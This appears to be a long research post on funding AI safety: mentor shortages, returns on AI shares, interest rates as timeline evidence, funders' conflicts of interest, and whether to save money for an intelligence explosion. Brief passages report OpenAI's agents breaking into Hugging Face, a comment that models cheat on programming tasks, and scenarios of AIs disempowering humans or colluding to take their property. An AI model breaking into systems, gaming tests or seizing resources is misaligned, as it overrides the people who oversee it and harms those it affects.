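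In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that AI safety had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, which was limiting growth even where money was available. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, so many promising newcomers never get started. More fellowships would mostly increase competition for the same jobs.

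Some of today's trainees will become mentors, but this takes years. Suppose each mentor trains one person a year and a fifth of trainees become mentors after five years. The number of mentors then grows by about 12% a year, regardless of how much money funders have. If a tenth of mentors also leave each year, growth falls to about 5%, no faster than invested money grows. Paying senior people to keep mentoring, or bringing in experienced researchers from other fields, may therefore do more to grow the field than adding places for beginners.

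Fast growth can also lower quality. Ord warned that it might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and the people MATS interviewed thought that organisations that expand too quickly overwhelm their senior staff. This is a good reason to grow more slowly, but not to put off field-building altogether, because a funder who waits and then has to expand the field in two years will face a worse version of the same problem.

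Trainees may also join teams that make AI more capable. MATS's alumni survey does not show how many do, because its categories for safety organisations and leading AI companies overlap almost completely in some groups. If the 20% of alumni outside AI safety all did capabilities work, and each cancelled out one safety researcher, the programme's benefit would fall by a quarter, from 80 researchers per hundred fellows to 60. The true loss is probably smaller, since some of these alumni do unrelated work and others would have gone into capabilities anyway.

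Finally, work done close to AI's arrival may be worth many times more than earlier work, as Ord's nearsightedness argument implies. This is often a reason to save money, but it can also favour training, because someone has to be ready to do the late work. In the example with three years left, the researcher's only useful year is the last one before AI arrives. If funders would pay $3 million for that year of work instead of $300,000, the training repays its cost more than 20 times over.

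That calculation assumes human researchers will still be scarce at the end, but Forethought expects AI to do much of the work by then. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior researchers for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more value on people who can choose research directions and judge AI output. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments could lose much of its value long before transformative AI arrives.

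## Investment returns driven by AI and funders who hold AI shares

The training example compared fellowships with shares that earn 5% a year. Someone who expects transformative AI soon may expect shares in AI companies to earn far more, which makes any spending now look worse by comparison. Very high returns would also change how fast a funder should spend, though they are not always a reason to wait. Some of the largest AI safety donors already own such shares, so their budgets depend on companies that their grantees study.

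### Why AI shares might earn so much

If AI takes over work that people do now, much of what employers spend on wages could go to the companies that own the AI systems and chips. But if other investors already expect this, they have bid up the price of those companies' shares, and a new buyer can expect only an ordinary return. A funder has reason to expect an exceptional return only if it thinks transformative AI is nearer or more profitable than other investors believe.

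Such a disagreement can pay well, as Anthropic's rise in value shows. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the company's value at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and around $1.1 trillion on 20 November 2026, the day after its shares began trading. That is an 18-fold rise in 20 months, although each early share gained less because the company issued new shares in that time.

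Other reports give higher values. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives $1.6 trillion at the end of the same week, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day. The reports probably count different sets of shares, because a drop from $1.76 trillion to $1.1 trillion would be almost 40%, while the share price fell only about 12% over the same period.

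A buyer today cannot count on a similar gain. Another tenfold rise would make Anthropic worth more than $11 trillion. That could happen if AI transforms the economy, but competition might push the price of AI labour down to its cost, or governments might tax away the profits. A funder who predicts timelines correctly could also lose money by owning the wrong companies.

### What interest rates suggest about timelines

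Interest rates give a broader test of what investors expect, because they do not depend on which AI company wins. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that short timelines should make real interest rates high whether AI goes well or badly, and used this reasoning to forecast AI's arrival from market prices. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money.

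The Ramsey relation, r = ρ + ηg, gives the size of the effect. With impatience (ρ) of 1%, growth (g) of 2% and an η of 1, the interest rate (r) is 3%. If everyone knows that growth will jump to 10% a year after ten years, the average rate on a 30-year loan should be about 8.3%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would rise from 3% to 8%.

When Chow and colleagues wrote, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, from which they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. A funder who accepts the first explanation should lengthen their timelines, while one who accepts the second should expect to profit from the market's mistake. Planning for AI within four years while assuming an ordinary 5% return is therefore a little inconsistent.

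But the test is weaker for moderate probabilities. In the same example, a 50% chance of the jump in growth raises the 30-year rate only to 4.7%, and a 20% chance raises it to 3.6%. If the jump happens, people will be so rich that a bond's payout will hardly matter to them, so its price depends mostly on the case without the jump. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain, but investors could still give it a 20% chance.

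Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, which could matter if AI brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects a treatment that adds 20 years of life, for example, might save more to afford it. The extinction half of the argument has a different weakness, which is that people who fear a catastrophe may still plan for the outcomes in which they survive, since only then will their savings or debts matter.

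Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, expects a larger effect on rates. In that model, each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Competition for that share lifts one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If people expect this competition, short-term rates should rise before transformative AI arrives.

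### Higher returns and the spending rate

Under the spending-rate formula, s = r − (r − δ)/η, a funder who expects 20% a year from AI shares should grant less now because of that return only if η is below 1. The table uses the ten-year median timeline, with a total discount rate of 7.4%.

| Yearly return | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
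| 20% | None | 7.4% | 13.7% |

If η is 2, a funder with $10 billion should raise its yearly budget from about $620 million to $1.37 billion when the expected return rises from 5% to 20%. The funder will be so much richer later that an extra dollar then would achieve little, so it should spend some of the expected gains now. If η is 0.5, extra dollars keep most of their value later, so the funder should spend less now and invest more. If η is 1, the funder should spend 7.4% of the fund a year at either return, but the fund grows by 12.6% a year at the higher return and shrinks by 2.4% a year at the lower one.

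Funders who disagree about whether high returns favour waiting may therefore be disagreeing about η without noticing. The formula also treats the return as steady and certain, but returns on AI shares are volatile and uncertain, and they will probably be highest when AI advances fastest.

### Mission-correlated investing

Mission-correlated investing means holding assets that return the most in the scenarios where the funder's money is most needed. AI shares might suit an AI safety funder because they should rise if AI advances quickly, which is also when the danger may be greatest.

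Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world AI shares rise tenfold, and in the slow world they halve. Cash keeps its value in both. Let F be the good that a dollar does in the fast world and S the good it does in the slow one. The expected value of a dollar is then

in shares: (10F + 0.5S) / 2

in cash: (F + S) / 2

Shares do more good than cash if 9F is greater than 0.5S, that is, if F is more than 1/18 of S. If a dollar does equal good in both worlds, shares do 5.25 times as much good as cash. If F is only 1/50 of S, shares do about 31% less good than cash.

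Most of that advantage comes from the assumed mispricing. An asset that either rises tenfold or halves would earn nothing on average if the fast world had about a 5% chance, so a funder who puts the chance at 50% disagrees strongly with the market. At 20%, shares are the better choice only if F is at least 22% of S, and at 10%, F must be at least half of S. At the market's 5%, they are better only if a dollar does more good in the fast world than in the slow one. A funder with no special insight into timelines therefore needs a good reason to believe this before choosing the shares.

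It might matter much less for several reasons. If AI progresses quickly enough, a funder may have no time to find projects, or may be unable to sell its shares before the important decisions. Governments and companies may pay for the obvious work. Forethought's view that the AI safety community will be rich by 2027 but unable to spend most of its money well also supports this conclusion.

A donor's best choice also depends on what other donors hold. If all the field's money were in AI shares, the field would have 20 times as much to spend in the fast world as in the slow one. With an η of 1 and equal needs, the last dollar would do a twentieth as much good in the fast world, just below the 1/18 threshold. A small donor in such a field should hold cash, even if AI shares have a 50% chance of a tenfold gain.

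The best share of the whole field's money to hold in AI shares, if needs are the same in both worlds, is:

| Chance of the fast world | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 94% | 29% |
| 20% | 100% | 31% | 11% |

Someone who thinks grants have steeply diminishing returns should keep most of the field's money out of AI shares, even though their expected return is excellent. Under that view, the field should hold 29% of its money in AI shares. This rises only to 42% if a dollar does twice as much good when AI advances quickly as when it advances slowly, at the same level of spending.

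### What AI safety funders own

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors. In early 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The article says the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

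Tallinn also invested in Anthropic early and has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The current value of his stake does not seem to be public. Chen suspects that both donors' wealth depends heavily on AI, which seems likely but is hard to check without a list of what they own.

The founders' pledges add much more exposure. The Associated Press reports that the 80% of equity they have promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion. The price closed at around $97 on the first day and fell to $85 the next afternoon. The drop cut the pledge's value by about $16 billion, roughly 16 times what Coefficient Giving is expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

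### The risk of a crash

Anthropic's shares fell on 20 November amid a wider fall in technology shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Associated Press describes the AI sector as volatile, citing high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia.

Anthropic's 12% fall is small compared with the 80% crash that Chen asked about. The 10% chance given for such a crash was only an AI model's rough guess. One commenter suggested getting a proper forecast from AI systems, because they now forecast better than people. That forecast would take little effort, and it would affect how much cash the field should hold.

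A concentrated investor may also have to sell when prices are low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs an investment fund that bets on fast AI progress. According to nightsky81 (2026), in *nightsky81's Shortform*, CNBC reported in July 2026 that heavy losses had forced the fund to sell its public shares. An investor who has sold gains nothing from a later recovery, even if their forecast was right. A charity that has promised several years of grants from its AI shares could face the same problem.

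If a crash in AI shares cut the field's spending by 80%, the last dollar would become five times as valuable, assuming an η of 1 and unchanged needs. Some people think funders need not worry much about a crash, because it would mean that AI had slowed and safety money was less urgent. That argument works only if needs also fall by 80% or more.

AI companies can lose their value while AI keeps advancing. Cheap rival models could destroy their profits, or lenders could stop funding data centres. Chen raises the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Suppose a crash caused by a real slowdown in AI progress reduces the need for safety funding by 90%, and any other crash leaves it unchanged. If more than one crash in nine is of the second kind, a dollar is worth more on average after a crash than without one.

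Even the 90% figure is too favourable to the argument. A slowdown gives researchers more years to use grants, and Forethought expects a dollar to have more impact when AI is slower. Organisations would also have to dismiss staff they had spent years training. With equal funding, losing 80% of the money would matter less in a slow world than in a fast one, but the difference is probably too small to make insurance pointless.

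Funders who hold AI shares can insure against a crash by selling some of them and keeping a few years' budget in cash or short-term government bonds. Shares in other companies may offer little protection, since one of Chen's commenters had talked to Anthropic employees who thought a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. Paying several years of a grant in advance also helps, because a later crash would not affect money already paid.

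### Objections to profiting from AI companies

Many people concerned about AI safety think it is wrong to own AI shares, however good the return. They compare it to a climate charity investing in oil. The investment might speed up AI, and the funder would then be helping to fund the problem it wants to solve.

How much buying AI shares speeds up AI depends on who receives the money. Someone who buys listed shares usually pays another investor, and the company gets nothing directly. Buying newly issued shares gives the company capital, but a safety funder who bought $1 billion of Anthropic's offering of about $93.5 billion would have supplied only about 1% of it, and someone else would probably have bought those shares if the funder hadn't.

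This defence is weaker for the early investments, made when Anthropic was small. Defenders reply that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so investors who cared less about safety would have bought the same shares. That may be true of the money, but backing from well-known safety donors could also have made the company look more responsible to recruits and other investors. Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". He now thinks AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

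Anthropic shares now give little power to investors who hope to influence the company from inside. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so if they vote together, the other shareholders cannot outvote them. Moskovitz was once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

The second objection is that funders who hold AI shares have a financial interest in companies that their grantees judge. If a funder has a $5 billion stake and new regulation cuts its value by a fifth, the funder loses $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety in a year. Stan cites a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Stan worries that scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies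 are worth. The case is not evidence that Redwood held back, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

The conflict has become harder to ignore as some in the safety community have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Researchers who want a ban on building more powerful AI may reasonably wonder whether a funder with billions in Anthropic shares will support them.

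Moving the Anthropic stake to a nonprofit means its owner no longer profits personally. But the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and while its name is secret, grantees cannot tell whether their own funder has a financial interest in the company. A better defence of holding the shares is that a safety funder should accept the loss if regulation slows AI, because the regulation achieves some of what the fund is trying to do. The people who run the fund may still find it hard to support regulation that would shrink their budget. Publishing the holdings and letting people with no stake decide the most sensitive grants would reduce the conflict of interest, and selling the shares would remove it.

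A funder can also bet on fast AI without owning AI companies. If the argument about interest rates is right, long-term rates will rise as more investors come to expect transformative AI, and the price of existing long-term bonds will fall. A rise from 3% to 5% would cut the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 45%. Betting a dollar against such a bond would earn about 45 cents, far less than a tenfold gain on shares. The bet would lose money if rates stayed the same.

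## What money could be worth after transformative AI

Large gains on AI shares help a charity only if the money can still do something useful after transformative AI arrives. Many people who expect AI soon say that money won't matter afterwards. They may mean that everyone will be dead or powerless, that someone will have taken the money, that goods will be so plentiful that more money adds little, or that the important choices will already have been made. A charitable fund should treat these possibilities differently from how a person saving for their own future would.

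### Four ways money could lose its value

If AI kills everyone, savings are worthless to both charities and private savers. But one person's savings hardly change the chance of extinction, so a private saver can plan just for futures in which people survive. An AI safety fund exists to lower that chance, which gives it a strong reason to spend now. People might also survive but have little power over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity keeps only a tiny share of the resources within reach. A private saver might live comfortably in that world, but a charity that hoped to influence the whole future would have almost no resources to do it with.

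Governments could also tax away or nationalise AI wealth, or a war over AI could destroy it. Dickens's very low expropriation rate is probably a poor guide to a change this large. If a government shared out all wealth equally, many private savers would end up richer, but a fund would lose its money, and the people who received it would have little reason to spend it on AI safety.

Abundance matters most to private savers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander writes that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. He adds that someone with no savings would stay as well off as today if charities and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth, and that far less would be enough if growth continued across the solar system. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

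A charity that fights poverty would have little left to do in such a world. A charity that aims to create as many happy lives as possible could always use more money, because the number of lives it can support grows almost in proportion to its resources. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* points out that a thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. A private saver who wants to live for millions of years, and has to pay for each of them, could also always use more money.

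Finally, the decisive choices may already have been made. Once AI companies have settled what goals their systems follow, and governments have settled who controls those systems, a charity can pay only for smaller improvements, whereas a private saver can enjoy being rich whoever runs the world. Forethought thinks important problems would remain even if humans avoided an AI takeover. Its paper *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses those problems and how donors might spend money after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

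### Why capital could matter more

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will buy more once AI can replace workers. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, for example, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. Talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. These limits would no longer apply with a talented AI, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can copy it. Laine did not mean this as advice to save, though, and encourages readers to do ambitious things before AGI arrives.

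Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40%, would approach 100% once AI and robots can do all the work. Machines and workers have so far needed each other, so when rich people accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. But an extra robot that can work without people would be useful however many there already were.

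The result depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with fixed technology, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital earns 30% of income, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.4%. If σ is 2, it rises to 81%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the American economy, but they expect advanced AI to push σ above 1.

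In that economy, the people who save most eventually own most of the capital. Trammell and Patel therefore expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of the world. The 5% minimum payout for American foundations would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Suppose capital returns 30% a year, a foundation spends 5% of its wealth each year, and other owners spend 15%. After 20 years, the ratio of the foundation's wealth to theirs would be 5.3 times what it was at the start.

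A fund would still have to own the right assets. Trammell and Patel expect private companies to earn some of the highest returns, and many of these companies are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A fund that held only public stocks could become much richer and still own a smaller share of the world's wealth, which would matter if it had to bid against other owners.

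Labour may also stay valuable for longer than this theory suggests. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses David Ricardo's fear during the Industrial Revolution that machines would take over the jobs around him. Machines did take over those jobs, but the share of prime-age adults in work in 2026 is higher than in any other year except 2000.

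### Whether property rights would survive

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds the assumptions absurd. The assumptions require humans to keep owning most capital and making sensible decisions about it while surrounded by far more capable AIs. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. He cites Beren Millidge's argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that human investors cannot buy a fair share of everything if AIs know much more about what will be valuable.

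Owners also need a government that will enforce their claims. Laine points out that states have had reason to treat people well because they needed workers and soldiers, and that AI removes this reason. Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power by being able to cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. Kulveit replies that these weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would then see a large, free population as a danger.

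In a comment on Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argued that property rights could survive. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users and obey the law. If this still works for superintelligent systems, today's property law could carry over, and the rich people in charge of AI companies and governments would have little reason to change it. Another commenter objected that models already cheat on programming tasks. Alexander replied that he was not claiming the method was reliable yet, but that if humanity survives, it may be because developers made it work. Lermen thinks this is unlikely, because companies wrote the specifications for chatbots and most of their contents would be irrelevant to a superintelligence.

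Giving AIs property rights might help protect human property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from a model in which humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering the other, even though the conflict would harm both. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could gain more from a long series of small trades than from fighting. Guive Assadi also argues for such rights in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks AIs with property rights would still end up owning nearly everything, and might then agree among themselves to take what humans had left. If AIs did own nearly everything, a fund could keep all its money for years and still lose almost all its influence.

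### Buying galaxies

If property rights survive and extend into space, a fund might buy the right to decide what happens in distant galaxies. It could fill them with happy lives, or stop anyone from using them to cause suffering. Aschenbrenner told friends he wanted to buy galaxies, according to The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*.

Galaxies might be cheap after transformative AI. *If the stars were given out today* uses Toby Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies within reach. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, so if people received galaxies in proportion to their wealth, someone with about $25,000 today would get one, provided their investments kept pace with everyone else's. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts only about 4 billion reachable galaxies, which would raise the price to $125,000. The price could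 also be much lower, because most people care little about places they will never see. But a buyer who paid almost nothing might not keep the galaxy, since later rulers could call the sale unfair and cancel it.

Enforcing ownership over such distances would be difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that nobody could punish violations, so every inhabited star system would need a government that enforces property rights with complete reliability. It proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system.

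Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, judged in 2026 that saving money to buy galaxies is worse than spending it on AI safety grants now, even if the savings grew 100-fold as a share of world wealth before superintelligence arrived. He added that buying galaxies could become competitive if safety funding rises, and that altruists may have nothing else to buy after an intelligence explosion. He and a collaborator hoped to publish a fuller analysis in May, but it does not seem to have appeared.

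A rough calculation supports his view. A fund of $10 billion owns 0.002% of the world's wealth, and a 100-fold gain would raise that to 0.2%. At best, the fund could then direct 0.2% of the reachable universe. One commenter on Laine's essay guessed that an extra $10 billion of AI safety grants would lower the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. If a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, the grants would save about 1% of that value in expectation. That is five times the fund's share after a 100-fold gain, and 500 times its share without one.

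However, nobody knows whether $10 billion would lower the risk that much. If it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and property rights were certain to survive, a fund that expected the 100-fold gain would do twice as much good by buying galaxies as by trying to lower the risk. A 50% chance that property rights fail would remove that advantage.

### The expected value of a dollar kept through the transition

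The table below combines these possibilities, using illustrative numbers. A dollar granted today has a value of 1. A dollar held instead grows 20-fold by the time transformative AI arrives, which is within the range Forethought considers plausible. For simplicity, world wealth has not yet grown at that point.

If the decisive choices are still open, a held dollar that has grown to $20 is worth 20 × 0.4 = 8 dollars granted now, because each dollar spent then does 40% as much good, perhaps by buying AI labour. The value for galaxies uses the calculation above, assuming a 20-fold gain and grants that lower the risk by one percentage point per $10 billion.

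| Outcome | Probability | Value of a dollar held | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is dead or disempowered | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Someone takes or redistributes the money | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance leaves little to buy | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The decisive choices are over | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Galaxies are for sale | 5% | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| The decisive choices are still open | 10% | 8 | 0.80 |
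| Total | 100% | | 0.86 |

With these numbers, granting the dollar now is slightly better. The last row has only a 10% chance but supplies 93% of the total, so the answer depends almost entirely on how likely it is that money can still influence the decisive choices, and how much it can achieve if so. Moving two percentage points of probability from the first row to the last raises the total to 1.02, which makes holding better. With the original probabilities, a fund that can spend only on AI safety gets nothing from abundance, galaxies or choices that are already over, but this lowers the total only to 0.80.

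The assumed return matters even more. A 10-fold return halves the total to 0.43, and a 100-fold return raises it to 4.3. The chance of death or disempowerment matters less. Raising it from 30% to 40%, and reducing the other probabilities in proportion, lowers the total to 0.74.

Returns may also be highest in the worlds where AI advances too quickly for money to be useful. Suppose the return is only 10-fold if the decisive choices are still open and 100-fold in every other row. The average return is then 91-fold, but the saved dollar is worth only 0.71, so granting it today is still better.

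## The proposal to save money for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving holds only if money can still affect the decisive choices once the intelligence explosion has begun. Forethought presented their July 2026 conversation as early research in progress, and no full paper seems to have followed by early December.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, because markets do not seem to expect transformative AI. A reader of Manifund's reply found this hard to believe, arguing that anyone who could earn that much without serious risk should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a good investor can expect more than 100% a year. At 100%, money grows tenfold in a little over three years. Returns that high also make present grants cheap, since $2 billion would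 pay for $1 billion of grants a year for eight years.

The second premise is that AGI is not a deadline for spending. If people still decide what AI systems work on for some time after AGI arrives, a funder that expects it in 2029 does not need to spend all its money by then.

The third premise is that AI labour would remove the hiring bottleneck, because a donor could pay for thousands of copies of an AI researcher. Stein-Perlman guesses that doubling the field's yearly grants would roughly halve the value of the last dollar, which corresponds to an η of 1. Spending 30 times as much would therefore reduce the last dollar's value to a thirtieth of what it is now. If AI labour lowered η to 0.3, the last dollar would keep 36% of its value after the same increase in spending. A donor with a very large fund would gain far more from this change than a small donor.

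The fourth premise is that relative prices will shift. Once AI makes intellectual work cheap, a donor could get drug designs or legal analysis for a small fraction of today's price, while laboratories, energy and land would become relatively expensive. MacAskill and Davidson also think the patent system would stop making sense. A patent usually lasts 20 years, and if a century of progress takes a decade, it would cover 200 years' worth of progress at the old pace. They expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions.

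They conclude from these premises that large donors should spend most of their money during the explosion. They think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors. One possible reason is that if large donors save, there will be plenty of money later, so small donors can achieve more by funding what large donors are neglecting now.

They also discuss how the plan could go wrong. New donors might crowd out the saved money, a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and a fund might drift from its aims unless its owner binds it to them. They also worry that spending too much attracts grifters and distorts the field. This concern is a reason to limit grants now, but it applies even more to a donor who tries to spend tens of billions within a few years.

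### What a grant for AI labour would buy

MacAskill and Davidson want donors to buy the work of AI researchers in fields that would otherwise fall behind. Their examples are biodefence, information security, interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside), population ethics and social choice theory.

In practice a grant would mostly pay for computing time. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #181*, from August 2026, lists the price of the Grok 4.6 model as $6 per million tokens, or fragments of words, that it writes. It also describes an unreleased version of Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. After 31 million tokens, Claude had not proved the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding partial result from 41.6% to 67.2%. At Grok's price, that many tokens would cost $186, though the newest models would probably cost more.

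At that price, $100 million would pay for about 540,000 attempts of the same size. If each one took someone a day to check, checking them all would take around 2,200 person-years, and the AI safety field had only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Cheap AI labour could therefore shift the bottleneck from hiring researchers to checking results.

Computers can check results in some fields. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has a similar way to check a plan for controlling superintelligence. Redwood Research and Anthropic developed the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which grades AI models' conceptual arguments, but Mowshowitz doubts that it will stay accurate above human level, because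 its tasks depend on matching human judgement.

The same difference between fields affects how much money each could absorb. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman of Forethought describes models that keep improving when they get far more computing time per task than they had in training. If this continues, spending 100 or even 10,000 times as much on one important task could make sense. Tillman expects the extra computing time to help most where small steps of progress are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. Information security might therefore absorb billions of dollars, while extra computing time for population ethics might soon stop producing better work.

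Stein-Perlman thinks buying AI labour and buying galaxies are the only two ways to spend almost unlimited sums well. He estimates that almost $100 billion is available for AI safety, while safety nonprofits use about $1 billion a year. But he calls the idea of buying AI labour very uncertain. Even if AI labour turns out to be important, he thinks donors might not be able to spend $10 billion or more on it effectively.

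Donors can already test the idea on a small scale. Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on agents, found that Claude had finally begun to speed up his work meaningfully. Grants made now for AI labour would show which kinds of safety research benefit most from it, at a tiny fraction of what it would cost to learn this during an explosion.

### Sellers who might refuse

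Even a donor with billions of dollars can buy good AI labour only if a company will sell it. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in tests. It also paused its own uses of the model that did not meet new security rules. OpenAI released Astra later that year, but even a short delay would matter in an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as now, withholding a model from the donor for three months would be like withholding it for two and a half years today.

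Companies also restrict how customers use released models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that block some biology questions, although Anthropic says a recent change prevents most false alarms. OpenAI sells its GPT-5.6-Cyber model only for authorised security work. Biodefence and information security are two of the main fields in the proposal, so grantees would need approval well before they needed the models.

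A donor could avoid depending on AI companies by renting chips and running a model whose weights are public, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer. The drawback is that such models are weaker. Mowshowitz took Meta's decision to publish its models largely as an admission that they were behind the best. Governments could restrict this option too, and the White House plans to extend its oversight of AI to open-weight models once they match the leading ones.

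Even willing sellers may charge a lot, because AI companies will want the same chips for their own research, which could be extremely profitable during an explosion. If a fund grows 20-fold while the price of AI labour rises tenfold, it can buy only twice as much as before. Shares in companies that own chips and data centres would give some protection, because their value should rise with the price of computing. A contract signed years ahead would give less protection than it seems to, since a supplier might prefer to break it and pay the penalty if the price rose tenfold.

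Another option is to promise money now and pay it later. The Center for Global Development recommends legally binding promises to pay for breakthroughs. Such a promise can change what companies work on years before they receive any money, and the donor pays nothing if nobody succeeds. A funder could offer $1 billion for a defence against engineered viruses and keep most of the money invested in the meantime. This works only if people can agree in advance on what counts as success, which is much harder for AI alignment than for a vaccine.

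### How much to grant in the meantime

MacAskill wants donors to keep making grants before the explosion. In a quote published by Manifund, he distinguishes between ordinary grants, investing to give later, and spending now to help a donor give more and better at the crucial time. He thinks the last option will often look best. It could pay for people who know how to direct AIs that do research, or for tests of whether the AIs' work is good.

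The right amount to save depends on how much good a saved dollar will do. The field should raise or cut this year's grants until the last dollar granted does as much good as a dollar saved. Suppose the field grants $1 billion a year, η is 1, and a dollar spent on AI labour during the intelligence explosion does a tenth as much good as the last dollar of this year's grants. In the table, the plan works if people still control events, companies agree to sell AI labour and the AI does useful research.

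| Growth of saved money | Chance that the plan works | Value of a saved dollar | Best total grants this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20% | 0.2 | $5 billion |
| 10-fold | 50% | 0.5 | $2 billion |
| 100-fold | 20% | 2 | $500 million |
| 100-fold | 50% | 5 | $200 million |

MacAskill and Davidson's range of plausible returns could justify either a fivefold increase in the field's grants or an 80% cut. But the calculation assumes that every dollar of AI labour is equally useful, which overstates the value of saving in the last two rows. If Stein-Perlman's $100 billion grew 100-fold, the field would have $10 trillion, and the last of those dollars would probably achieve very little. Raising grants now therefore looks more reasonable than it does in the table.

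### Work that takes calendar time

For a donor with $10 billion, the 5% that Manifund attributes to MacAskill's draft means granting $500 million before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure of 30 to 50% means granting $3 billion to $5 billion. The gap partly reflects a disagreement about preparation. Manifund agrees that preparatory spending is valuable, but thinks ordinary grants achieve much the same thing because they start organisations that can use more money later. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders.

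Funders also need practice. Manifund doubts that a donor can move quickly from small grants to huge ones, and cites MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who tried. One donor is weak evidence, and the reply does not discuss how Scott's grants turned out. The argument about feedback is stronger. A funder who makes grants in 2027 can use the results to adjust in 2029, while one who starts in 2029 has to learn during the intelligence explosion.

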